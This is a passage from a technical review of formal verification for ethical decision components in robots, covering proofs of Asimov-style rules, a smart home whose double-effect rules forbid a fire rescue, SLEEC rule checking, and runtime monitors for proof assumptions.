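| Rescue against orders | The "human" walks towards danger and has ordered the robot there too | Intercepted the "human", then obeyed |
| Rescue with the extra rules | As in the first rescue, with smaller danger distances | Intercepted the "human" closer to the danger, at a point that allowed a longer wait |

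Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each of five situations. The trials are evidence that the simulator, planner and motors work together well enough in those situations. In the rescues, for instance, the robot met the "human" despite errors in the predicted walking times. All the trials took place in a laboratory, and Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

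### Three properties, and their printed formulas

The proof covers the ethical component alone. For a choice between two tasks, Bremner and colleagues describe three properties, one for each law. At every moment:

1. The chosen task does not put the human in more danger than the other task would.
2. If the chosen task leaves the robot further from where the human ordered it to go, the other task would put the human in more danger.
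3. If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the other task would either leave the robot further from where the human ordered it to go or put the human in more danger.

These properties are stricter than the four for the aircraft, which allowed some wrong choices between plans whose gravest violations were equal. Choosing a task that is equal to another on the human's safety but worse on obedience breaks the second property. Choosing one that is equal on both but worse on the robot's safety breaks the third. The properties leave only the two extra rules untested.

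The formulas printed in the paper do not match these descriptions, however. In simplified notation, the one for the first law is

$$\Box\,(B\,\textit{current}(t_1) \rightarrow \neg\,(t_1 \prec_{hd} t_2))$$

where $\textit{current}(t_1)$ means that the component has chosen task 1, and $hd$ stands for the human's distance from danger. The paper's text explains $t_1 \prec t_2$ as "task 1 is preferable", and Dennis and Fisher explain it the same way in their 2024 account. Read like this, the formula forbids the component from choosing the task that is safer for the human. The two tasks need to change places.

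The paper's formal definition of $\prec$ is the reverse of the one in its text. The formal definition makes the first formula correct but reverses the second, so neither reading works for both. The third formula swaps the human's danger and the robot's danger. Under the reading in the text, its "if" condition describes a choice that a correct component never makes, so the formula would pass without testing the third law.

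These are probably mistakes in writing up the study. A correct component would have failed the first formula as printed, but Bremner and colleagues report that all three checks succeeded. Anyone who repeats the work should start from the descriptions in words.

### From two tasks to three

With two tasks, each check covered 1,192 states and took 43 to 52 seconds. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the checker after a week without a result.

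Counting the possible inputs gives an idea of the reason, though only as an illustration, since the checker's states are not the same as these inputs. The component receives one yes-or-no belief about whether the human is close to danger. For each pair of tasks, it also receives three comparisons with three possible results each, and two comparisons, for walking distance and waiting time, with two possible results each. That gives $3^3 \times 2^2 = 108$ combinations per pair, and a total of $2 \times 108^p$ for $p$ pairs.

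| Tasks | Pairs | Input combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 216 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,519,424 |
| 4 | 6 | about 3 trillion |
| 5 | 10 | about 4 × 10²⁰ |

This kind of growth is known as state-space explosion, and it limits model checking in general.

In the three-task check, Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the component eventually chooses some task. The other three properties restrict only the tasks that it does choose, so a component that never chose anything would satisfy them all. The attempt quickly failed because the verification environment was unconstrained, meaning that it set each comparison independently of the others. It could therefore make task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is then the best, so BDIPython selects none.

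Measured distances cannot form a cycle like this. If task 1 keeps the human further from danger than task 2 does, and task 2 keeps them further than task 3 does, then task 1 must also keep them further than task 3 does. Bremner and colleagues added this rule to a constrained environment, which excludes combinations they assume can't occur. They also required the overall ranking of the tasks to be consistent. These constraints removed the false alarm and many of the inputs. For example, if every comparison had to fit a consistent ranking, the 2.5 million combinations would fall to 158,184.

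With the constraints in place, all the checks succeeded. Checking each of the three properties for Asimov's laws needed 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours, and the proof that the component always chooses a task took about three days. Adding one more task had made the checks about five thousand times slower, even with the constraints.

Constraining the environment makes the proof depend on the constraints. These seem safe as long as the simulator measures each task once and the component uses the same numbers throughout, but they could fail if the program reran a noisy simulation for every comparison. Engineers can monitor such constraints after deployment.

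Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because their planner adds three. But in the rescue demonstrations, the component compared five tasks (the two objects and the three meeting points). The checker did not cover that case and, by the count above, could not have.

A short argument largely extends the two-task result to five tasks. The component chooses a task only if it beats each of the others in a one-to-one comparison. If it chose wrongly among five tasks, the chosen task must have wrongly beaten one of the other four, which the two-task check rules out. The argument assumes that the code treats every pair of tasks in the same way, which a person can confirm by reading the code. For the three laws, the 50-second check plus this argument may be worth more than the three-day check.

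### Faster checkers

Much of the computing time is due to AJPF, the model checker. The ethical component makes a single choice from a fixed set of comparisons, so a simple program that tried all 2.5 million cases one after another would probably finish in minutes. A model checker is more useful for an agent like the satellite, which makes a series of decisions while its inputs keep changing.

Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite an earlier comparison in which AJPF took 9 hours to check a property that SPIN, a conventional model checker, checked in 65 seconds. They also note that AJPF explores all the states again for each new property.

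As an alternative, researchers have translated an agent into a model for faster checkers. They describe the agent in a language called vGOAL and use the language's interpreter to work out which states can follow which. They then pass the result to NuSMV, which checks ordinary properties, or to Storm, which calculates probabilities. Because translation can introduce errors, they also prove that the model behaves the same way as the original description. They tested the method on a logistics system with three mobile robots.

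Other tools avoid listing the states one by one. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a checker that uses logical formulas to represent many states at once. It was faster than a tool that visits each state, but in one mode its running time rose sharply as the programs included more kinds of event. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) presents a tool that merges similar states before the check. It works from separate descriptions of the agents and does not need to build the full set of states.

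Some very fast results concern an easier problem. *Agentproof* (2026) checks AI agents' workflows, represented as graphs of connected steps, for faults in how the steps connect and in the order of events. It takes only about 105 milliseconds to check a graph with 5,000 nodes, but it does not explore which action an agent would choose in each situation.

AJPF is slow but still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses it to check a BDI agent responsible for a robot's safety. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend it because it works on the agent's own code. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they checked a translation of their component, so they had AJPF's slowness without this advantage. They suggest building a model checker that works directly on Python.

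## Testing whether the rules themselves are right

An ethical component can follow its rules in every case and still do something its designers would never have wanted. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their work on a smart home whose software can switch on the lights and try to evacuate the residents. In their scenario, a fire starts after dark and the residents cannot get out without light, but the ethical rules forbid the rescue because the lights would use a little electricity.

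### The smart home that would not evacuate

The rules came from the principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology and covers actions with both good and bad consequences. Such an action can be acceptable if the good outweighs the bad, but the agent must not intend the bad consequence or use it as a means to the good one.

The software applies the principle to a causal model, which lists what leads to what. Dennis and Fisher's simplified version has four links:

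- The lights are on if the software switches them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave the house if the software attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or if there is no danger in it.

A consequence can also have a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Having the lights on scores −1 and people being safe scores +10. The other consequences have no scores in the model, so they presumably count as 0. The designers also record the intended result of each action. Switching on the lights is meant to result in the lights being on, and an evacuation attempt is meant to result in people leaving.

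An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself does not have a negative utility.
2. None of its intended consequences has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

The software applies the fourth condition with a "but-for" test. It removes one consequence, keeps the rest of the situation fixed, and checks whether the other consequence still happens.

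Suppose the software switches on the lights and attempts an evacuation during the fire. People can see, so they leave and are safe. The total utility is 10 − 1 = 9, which meets the fifth condition. To check the fourth condition, the software removes "the lights are on". There is no daylight, so people cannot see, the evacuation fails, and they remain in danger. The lights were therefore a means to safety, and because having them on has negative utility, the fourth condition forbids the rescue.

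The alternatives fail as well:

| Option | Result at night | Total utility | A condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation | People leave and are safe | 9 | 4 |
| Evacuation only | People cannot see, so they stay | 0 | 5 |
| Lights only | People can see but stay | −1 | 5 |
| Neither | People stay | 0 | 5 |

The fourth condition depends only on whether a utility is below zero, so even a cost of one thousandth would block the rescue. The condition would not apply in daylight, because people could see without the lights.

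Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the fourth condition, but the printed example also violates the second and third. It violates the second because the lights being on is an intended consequence with a negative utility. It violates the third because neither intended consequence has a positive utility. People leaving adds no utility, and their safety is not listed as an intention. With these numbers, even a daytime evacuation would be impermissible. The full model may not have these problems, but anyone who reuses the simplified one should correct them too.

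Dennis and Fisher are moving towards a repair that attaches the cost to electricity consumption instead of to the lights. Consumption is a further result of the lights being on, and nobody's escape depends on it, so the fourth condition no longer blocks the rescue. The repair is sensible, but its success is worrying because both models describe the same house and the same fire, and whether the rescue is permissible depends on which description the designer happens to write down.

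### Approving the rules and checking their results

Explicit rules still need this kind of checking, even when stakeholders can read them and sign off on them. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample to some people's argument that this approval makes a system correct by construction. Each causal link is common sense, the utilities look reasonable, and double effect is a respected principle. A stakeholder could approve all of them, even in plain English, without noticing that together they forbid the rescue. The developers missed it themselves because they had not fully grasped the principle's conditions.

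One example cannot show how often approval fails, but it is enough to refute the claim that approval is sufficient. It would help if stakeholders approved the system's behaviour as well as its rules, but they would first need to find out how the system behaves, which is the purpose of the checking.

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth checking into two classes. The first covers whether the mechanism follows its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the option the theory rates as least bad. The proofs for the robot with Asimov's laws belong to this class. The second covers whether the rules give the expected answer in chosen scenarios. The smart home's software applies double effect faithfully, so it could pass every check in the first class, and only a check in the second would reveal the problem.

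To write a scenario check, engineers fix the facts that define the scenario, leave everything else open, and state the action they expect. For the fire, this gives

$$\Box\,(B\,\textit{fire} \rightarrow \Diamond D\,\textit{evacuate})$$

where $D$ means that the agent has attempted the action. In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The formula does not mention the time of day, so the model checker has to try both day and night. For the double-effect agent, a fire at night is a counterexample.

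Dennis and Fisher also checked the aircraft's emergency landing this way. They added an empty field to the three unsafe sites and had the checker try every combination of available sites. One expectation was that the aircraft lands on the road only if it has no empty field to land in. In the same notation, this could be written

$$\Box\,(D\,\textit{land\_on\_road} \rightarrow \neg B\,\textit{empty\_field})$$

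Because the expected answer comes from people's judgement of the case rather than from the stored policy, a check like this can catch a ranking that someone entered backwards. It is also easy to repeat. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system which learns its rules from users could recheck those rules against standard scenarios.

The main weakness is that someone has to think of the right scenarios. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, repeats the observation that testing an agent on scenarios is inherently incomplete, because nobody can identify all the critical ones. Model checking covers every variation within a scenario, but not scenarios that nobody wrote.

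### Juno and rules that depend on context

Dennis and Fisher built the smart-home example in Juno, a system that Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Juno addresses another way rules can be wrong, by suiting one situation but not another. For instance, people usually want to see in the evening, but not when they are trying to sleep.

Juno stores a default ethical model and a set of contexts. Each context has a guard, which is a formula such as "it is night", and an update to the model. The agent repeats the following cycle:

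1. It updates its beliefs.
2. It returns to the default model and applies every update whose guard is true.
3. It passes the result to an ethical reasoner, which works out the permissible actions.
4. It carries out one of them, or does nothing if there are none.

By default, being able to see has a value of 10 and using electricity has a value of −1, so switching on the lights on a dark evening has a net value of 9. At night, the value of seeing drops to 0 and being awake has a value of −1, so the lights stay off. In Juno, contexts that can apply at the same time must not give different values to the same thing. This prevents contradictions, but designers have to settle any conflict between contexts in advance.

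Dennis and colleagues tested Juno with two ethical theories. The utilitarian reasoner adds up the utilities of each option's consequences and permits only the options with the highest total. The Kantian reasoner follows Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. An action uses a person as a means if it affects them on the way to its goal, and this is acceptable only if the goal also benefits them:

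$$\forall p\;(\textit{means}(p) \rightarrow \textit{end}(p))$$

When children are noisy while a parent watches television, the house can switch on a games console to keep them quiet. The utilitarian agent does this, but the Kantian agent does not, because the children don't benefit from the parent watching television, even though they enjoy the game. If the parent is wrapping presents instead, the Kantian agent switches on the console, because the children benefit from that goal.

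The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions. On a quiet evening it permits both evacuating the house and switching on the lights without ranking them, so Dennis and colleagues had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions.

AJPF then checked the fire property for both agents, trying every combination of contexts and every order in which the contexts could change. Both agents passed. However, the property requires only an attempt to evacuate, so an attempt in the dark would satisfy it even though, according to the causal model in the double-effect example, nobody would get out. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that waited an hour would pass. A more useful property would require the lights to be on and set a time limit.

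### SLEEC rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are a way of writing such requirements with built-in time limits. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for deriving them from broad principles such as dignity and privacy. Designers work with stakeholders to choose the relevant principles, match them to the robot's capabilities, and write preliminary rules. They then look for concerns and conflicts and refine the rules by adding exceptions, called defeaters.

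*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why. But if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show how checking can improve a set of rules. Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

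- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later. The first rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, and the second forbids one until four minutes have passed. The robot cannot obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the call is due. This removes the conflict but protects the person's refusal for only a quarter as long, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would remove the conflict and keep the four-minute ban when there is no fire. A checker can confirm that either change removes the conflict, but people have to decide which is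 better.

The second problem is more serious. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when help is most urgent. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) present in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, looks for five kinds of fault:

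- *Vacuous conflict:* triggering a rule always leads to breaking some rule.
- *Situational conflict:* this happens only in certain situations, such as a refusal followed by a smoke alarm.
- *Redundancy:* removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- *Restrictiveness:* the rules make a desirable behaviour impossible, such as calling help for an unconscious person.
- *Insufficiency:* the robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable.

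The first three need only the rules, but for the last two, someone also has to state what the robot must be able to do or must never do. These are scenario checks in another form, with the same weakness.

People do make such mistakes when they write rules. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues report nine case studies in which eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules. The checks found 62 faults. Kolyakov and colleagues report 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules and do not explain the difference.

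Kolyakov and colleagues also tested whether clearer explanations help people fix the faults. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved one conflict and one insufficiency with the old version of the tool, and another of each with the new version. Everyone was faster with the new version, by 23% to 60% for conflicts and 27% to 62% for insufficiencies. These numbers are rough because only four people took part and the cases differed between versions. The new version also completed parts of the rules automatically, which saved time regardless of the explanations. The study did not measure whether the repaired rules were ethically better.

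### Enforcing the rules on a running robot

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a system that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). A monitor translates sensor data into conditions such as "the user is asleep". The system then uses a formal model of the rules to determine what the robot must do, and sends the robot tasks that override its current plans. Engineers can replace the rules without changing the robot's other software.

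Their scenario is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules and revised them after interviews with four experts. They then generated 750 test cases with random conditions and ran them on a small wheeled robot, using simulated sensor readings. The system produced the expected instruction in every case, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. They also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, though that prototype did not yet implement time limits.

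The expected instructions came from the same nine rules, so the tests show that the system follows its rules and not that the rules are good. One of the mealtime rules illustrates the difference. If the patient is not ready to eat, the robot does the following:

| Condition | Robot's response |
|---|---|
| No exception applies | Reminds the patient to eat |
| Unless the patient is asleep | Gently wakes the patient, and alerts a nurse if this takes more than 5 minutes |
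| Unless the patient is in REM sleep | Lets the patient sleep and informs a nurse |
| Unless the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) | Alerts a nurse |

In the formal version, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. The robot therefore alerts the nurse about the risk of hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep, though most readers would assume that this risk overrides everything above it. If the patient is awake and at risk, the robot should remind them to eat under this rule, and doing so would pass the tests.

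The robot also monitors the patient's glucose, and its ordinary software may alert staff anyway. De Sanctis and colleagues similarly say of an exercise rule that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems. Still, a scenario check requiring an alert whenever a patient is at risk would have exposed the gap immediately. The interviews apparently did not expose it. All four experts worked in computing and had published on SLEEC rules, and the last one interviewed suggested only minor changes.

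### Proving what an agent ought to do

Other researchers state ethical rules in deontic logic, which has operators for "it is obligatory that" ($O$), "it is permitted that" ($P$) and "it is forbidden that" ($F$). Forbidding something is the same as requiring that it not happen, so $F\varphi$ is equivalent to $O\neg\varphi$. In the smoke-alarm conflict, one rule gives $O\,\textit{call}$ and the other gives $O\,\neg\textit{call}$, which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction.

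A theorem prover derives what follows from such rules. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed this approach for robots in the 2000s. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* mentions an early implementation by Arkoudas and colleagues of a deontic logic for several agents in the Athena theorem prover. Context is also easier to handle than in Juno, because a logical rule can include "if it is night" as a condition.

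Newer versions add operators for time, such as "always". *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses them to state obligations and prohibitions for research that studies mental health through financial data. Drechsler and Plump describe work by Priya and Rao, who used a theorem prover to check fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They also describe work by Ghosh and Smith, who combine the two methods by labelling actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then using model checking.

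A theorem prover can cover systems with infinitely many states because it does not have to visit them one by one. But difficult proofs often need human help, as Costantini notes, whereas a model checker runs automatically. With either method, the rules still need to be tested. For example, given the smart home's causal model and the conditions of double effect, a theorem prover would correctly derive that the rescue is forbidden.

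### When people disagree about what is right

Every scenario check needs an expected answer, and people often disagree about what it should be. Dennis and Fisher discuss the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People disagree about many versions of the problem, and small changes in the story can change their answers. One objection to verifying ethical decisions at all is therefore that if nobody can say what the correct output is, there is no specification to verify against.

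The objection rules out a proof that a component always does the right thing. But engineers can check that a component follows its theory and that its rules do not contradict each other, because neither check assumes the theory is true. They can also check the component on cases where people agree. For example, Juno's two reasoners disagree about the games console, but both agents attempt to evacuate in a fire.

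This example is weaker than it looks, because the Kantian reasoner only permitted the evacuation, while the utilitarian one selected it. It still shows that people with different ethical theories can agree on a property and prove that both reasoners satisfy it.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between "hard ethics", constraints that are not negotiable, such as safety, and "soft ethics", values that allow trade-offs, such as privacy and autonomy. Its example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient withdraws consent for full monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors, continuing would violate the new consent settings, but stopping would defeat the purpose of the monitoring. The distinction is useful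 for deciding what to prove first, but people can disagree about which values are negotiable, and a patient may well consider consent non-negotiable.

Townsend and colleagues aim to identify where people agree and disagree. They accept that discussion may reveal deeper disagreements than people expected and that some moral conflicts will remain. Calinescu and colleagues go further and say that developers may have to cancel a system if stakeholders cannot agree on its requirements. They consider this a good outcome because it prevents the release of a robot that could violate people's norms. However, cancelling a care robot also means that it won't be there to call for help when someone falls.

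Partial properties are also limited because the component still has to act in the cases they leave out. A robot that waits one minute after a refusal treats people differently from one that waits four, whether or not anyone agreed on the number. It also matters who took part in the agreement. Dennis and colleagues ask who is left out when designers consult stakeholders, and when society's values should override a user's. Even the fire property may need an exception for some blocks of flats, where the official advice can be to stay inside unless the fire reaches your own home.

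## Listing what the proof assumes about the rest of the system

An ethical component is one part of a larger machine. Sensors supply its beliefs, planners supply its options and motors carry out its choices. A proof about the component applies to the behavior of the whole machine only if these other parts work as the proof assumes.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can write this dependence down as a contract. The component guarantees a property $G$, provided that its surroundings satisfy an assumption $A$. If $C$ describes how the component behaves and $E$ describes how its surroundings behave, the rule is

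$$\text{from}\quad C \wedge A \Rightarrow G \quad\text{and}\quad E \Rightarrow A, \quad\text{conclude}\quad C \wedge E \Rightarrow G$$

A proof about the component supplies the first premise. Someone has to establish the second separately.

Dennis gives a two-part example in a keynote paper that has the same title as the 2013 article, *Verifying autonomous systems*. In a vehicle platoon, a person drives the lead vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join, a vehicle must send the leader a request and wait until another vehicle has made room. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that a vehicle never starts to join if it never believes that the leader has confirmed its request. They then used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, to prove that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle ahead of it has already opened a gap. Dennis concludes that no vehicle starts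 to join without a gap.

In the rule, $G$ is "the vehicle starts to join only if there is a gap", and $A$ is "the vehicle believes it has confirmation only if there is a gap". The UPPAAL result almost establishes $A$, but it concerns agreements the vehicle *receives*, while the AJPF result concerns what the vehicle *believes*. Connecting them also requires that the vehicle never believes in a confirmation that did not arrive, which neither property includes as stated. If a fault left an old confirmation in the vehicle's memory, the vehicle could steer into a closed gap while both proofs remained valid.

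The same reasoning works for more than two parts. Dennis's other example is a rescue rover with separate contracts for the agent that picks its destination, the agent that carries out its plans, and the route planner. Together, the contracts imply that if every available plan needs more power than the battery has, the rover eventually heads for its charger, unless there is no route to it. The first agent's contract covers any set of destinations, but AJPF checked it only for specific ones, so the general version is still an assumption.

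Researchers often leave assumptions vague or unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about software that controls physical systems. They found that papers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely state those about neural networks. An ethical component often gets its information about the world from these parts of the system.

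### Six conditions of the guarantee

A proof about an ethical component assumes the six conditions below. They combine limits that the studies discussed so far mostly report one at a time, and none of those studies lists every assumption. Each condition comes with an example of how a robot could fail if the condition did not hold.

1. *The component and its policy are unchanged.* After a repair, an engineer loads a policy file with the ranks reversed. When the aircraft's brakes fail, it heads for the manned aircraft.
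2. *Every consequential action passes through the component.* A care robot's ethical component decides when the robot may enter a bedroom, but a vacuuming program sends its own commands to the wheels and drives in.
3. *The component's inputs lie in the range that the checker covered.* A delivery robot relies on a proof that assumes a maximum speed for obstacles. A faster one approaches, and the robot brakes too late.
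4. *The component's beliefs and annotations are true.* A car sees a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus, believes that a pedestrian is crossing, and brakes hard in front of a lorry.
5. *The system executes what the component selects, and does so in time.* A robot chooses to step between a person and a hazard but falls over on the way.
6. *An acceptable option is among those offered.* A route planner overlooks an empty field, so the low-fuel aircraft correctly picks the road from a list of three bad landing sites.

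If all six hold, the system's behaviour follows the ethical policy, good or bad, as far as the proved properties go.

The conditions also help identify the problems that more flexible systems cause. Learning can make beliefs false or move inputs outside the range the checker covered. Open-ended planning can produce actions that bypass the component or carry the wrong annotations. Self-modification can change the component itself.

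### One robot against the six conditions

The nuclear-inspection robot in *Safe-ROS* shows how much work remains to check a proof's assumptions after the proof succeeds. Its verified agent handles safety rather than ethics, but it oversees the rest of the robot as an ethical component would. The agent's only plan is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

The robot's ordinary navigation software sends speed commands to a small program called an interceptor, which normally forwards them to the motors. When the agent orders a stop, the interceptor sends a speed of zero instead. The developers modelled this program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it sends only zero speeds while a stop request is active. This is good evidence that navigation commands cannot bypass the agent, but it does not rule out another program commanding the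 motors directly.

The proof also covers only the Dafny model, not the Python program that runs on the robot, and the two may differ. According to the paper's text, the robot can move again once the stop signals end. But in the model, it can move again only after a message cancels the stop, and the agent code printed in the paper never sends that message.

The AJPF proof shows that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. The requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express deadlines. The missing deadline matters because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The agent's plan also adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the stop command, without waiting for a measurement, so the property would hold even if the motors did not respond.

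The printed verification environment supplies the input "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". If that were the whole environment, the agent would never believe it was too close, and the property would be true whatever the agent's plan was. The full code may supply "too close" elsewhere, but a reviewer would need to check.

The agent also uses the same laser scanner and computer as the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. The developers say that a final version should have separate hardware and redundant sensors. The operating system is not verified to functional-safety standards. The agent's only option is to stop, which the developers note may be unsafe near a hazard.

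In laboratory tests the robot stopped every time, including when people moved obstacles while it was driving. This suggests the parts work together in ordinary conditions. Most of the gaps above concern faults and situations that the tests did not include.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers cannot establish every assumption before deployment, because some depend on what people and other machines do later. They can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when something breaks an assumption or rule. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) write the combined result as

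$$(A \Rightarrow G) \wedge (\neg A \Rightarrow \textit{Alarm})$$

In words, either the assumption holds and the component keeps its guarantee, or the assumption fails and the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor has to test the same assumption that the proof used. If engineers write the verification environment and the monitor separately, the two can end up making different assumptions. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by generating both from one specification, written as a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. For instance, it can rule out the driver braking before they have stopped accelerating. One program turns the expression into an environment for AJPF. At run time, another program checks each event in turn against the same expression and reports any that the expression does not allow.

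Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With every combination of inputs allowed, the check covered 4,906 states and took about 32 minutes. They then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduced the check to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

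To see what happens when an assumption is wrong, the researchers changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. The property was now false in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. Yet the check with the two assumptions still succeeded, because they ruled out such a driver. In a motorway simulator, a driver could crash the car this way. The monitor reported which assumption had failed, but only when the unsafe acceleration began, so the driver was already doing something dangerous.

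One formula in the paper would undermine the link between monitor and proof if implemented literally. The two assumptions rule out certain pairs of events occurring together, such as pressing both pedals, but the formula for the verification environment requires exactly one event from each pair. Of the 16 input combinations, the assumptions as described leave 10, while the formula leaves 4. In those four, the driver is always pressing one pedal and is already braking whenever conditions are unsafe, so the checker would never test whether the agent brakes by itself. The monitor would also report nothing when a real driver pressed neither pedal. This may only be an error in the write-up, but anyone who reuses the method should compare the two generated programs.

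A 2021 extension, *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, adds a more readable specification language and a second test case, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

### What to do after an alarm

If an alarm goes off during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and run the proof again. After deployment, the system has to respond at once. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, switching to a failsafe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe. They also point out that a broken assumption is not always dangerous. A driver who presses both pedals may break an assumption without causing harm, and a robot that shuts down at every alarm could become useless.

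The delivery robot with the fast obstacle comes from Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*. It brakes when the distance to an oncoming obstacle falls to

$$d = d_{\text{brake}} + v_{\max}\, t_{\text{brake}} + b$$

where $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's braking distance, $v_{\max}$ is the assumed maximum speed of the obstacle, $t_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's braking time, and $b$ is a buffer. In their example the robot assumes a maximum of 0.2. The proof applies while the obstacle's real limit is 0.15, but not when it rises to 0.25. The monitor detects this and the robot enters a "passive safe" state, from which it can brake to a standstill without hitting anything.

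This fallback has two limits. The monitor can react to a fast obstacle only after the sensors have measured its speed, so whether the robot can still stop in time depends partly on the sensors' range. And passive safety rules out collisions only while the robot is moving, so the obstacle may still run into the robot after it stops.

A system may also have better options than stopping. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground every second. When its antenna fails, the monitor detects that the aircraft can no longer meet this requirement and alerts the agent. The agent then checks whether the antenna can still send and, if not, whether another part of the aircraft can send the reports instead. As a last resort, it makes an emergency landing.

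An emergency landing can itself be an ethical choice, as the low-fuel case shows, and the ethical component would have to make that choice just when one of the conditions its proof assumes has failed. Engineers therefore need to verify that the fallback works under the faults that trigger it. If the camera has failed, for example, the fallback should not depend on the component's beliefs about where people are.

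### What monitors miss

Some violations produce no alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a program that calculates distance travelled from a list of GPS readings, one per line. The first version reads three numbers at a time (time, latitude and longitude), and the second reads a line at a time. If the line breaks disappear, the first version still works, but the second treats the whole list as one line, uses only the first reading and gives a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because it receives only the numbers that the program has read, and these look normal.

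A monitor that receives only an ethical component's beliefs has the same problem. It can detect that a combination of beliefs falls outside the range the checker covered, but not that the camera mistook a picture for a pedestrian. Fisher and colleagues note that an agent can easily detect when a sensor that should update 20 times a second drops to 10. A sensor that has lost its calibration and sends wrong readings on time is often harder to detect.

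| Condition | What a monitor can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Component and policy unchanged | Whether the stored files match the verified ones | A change by software that can also alter the monitor |
| No bypass | Commands on the channels it watches | A channel that nobody listed |
| Inputs in range | Whether the checker covered this combination | Inputs that other software has dropped or altered on the way |
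| True beliefs and annotations | Late or implausible readings, and sensors that disagree | A plausible reading that is wrong |
| Choice executed in time | Whether measured movement matches the command | A mismatch that the sensors do not register |
| Acceptable option offered | Whether every option offered breaks a rule | A better option that the planner overlooked |

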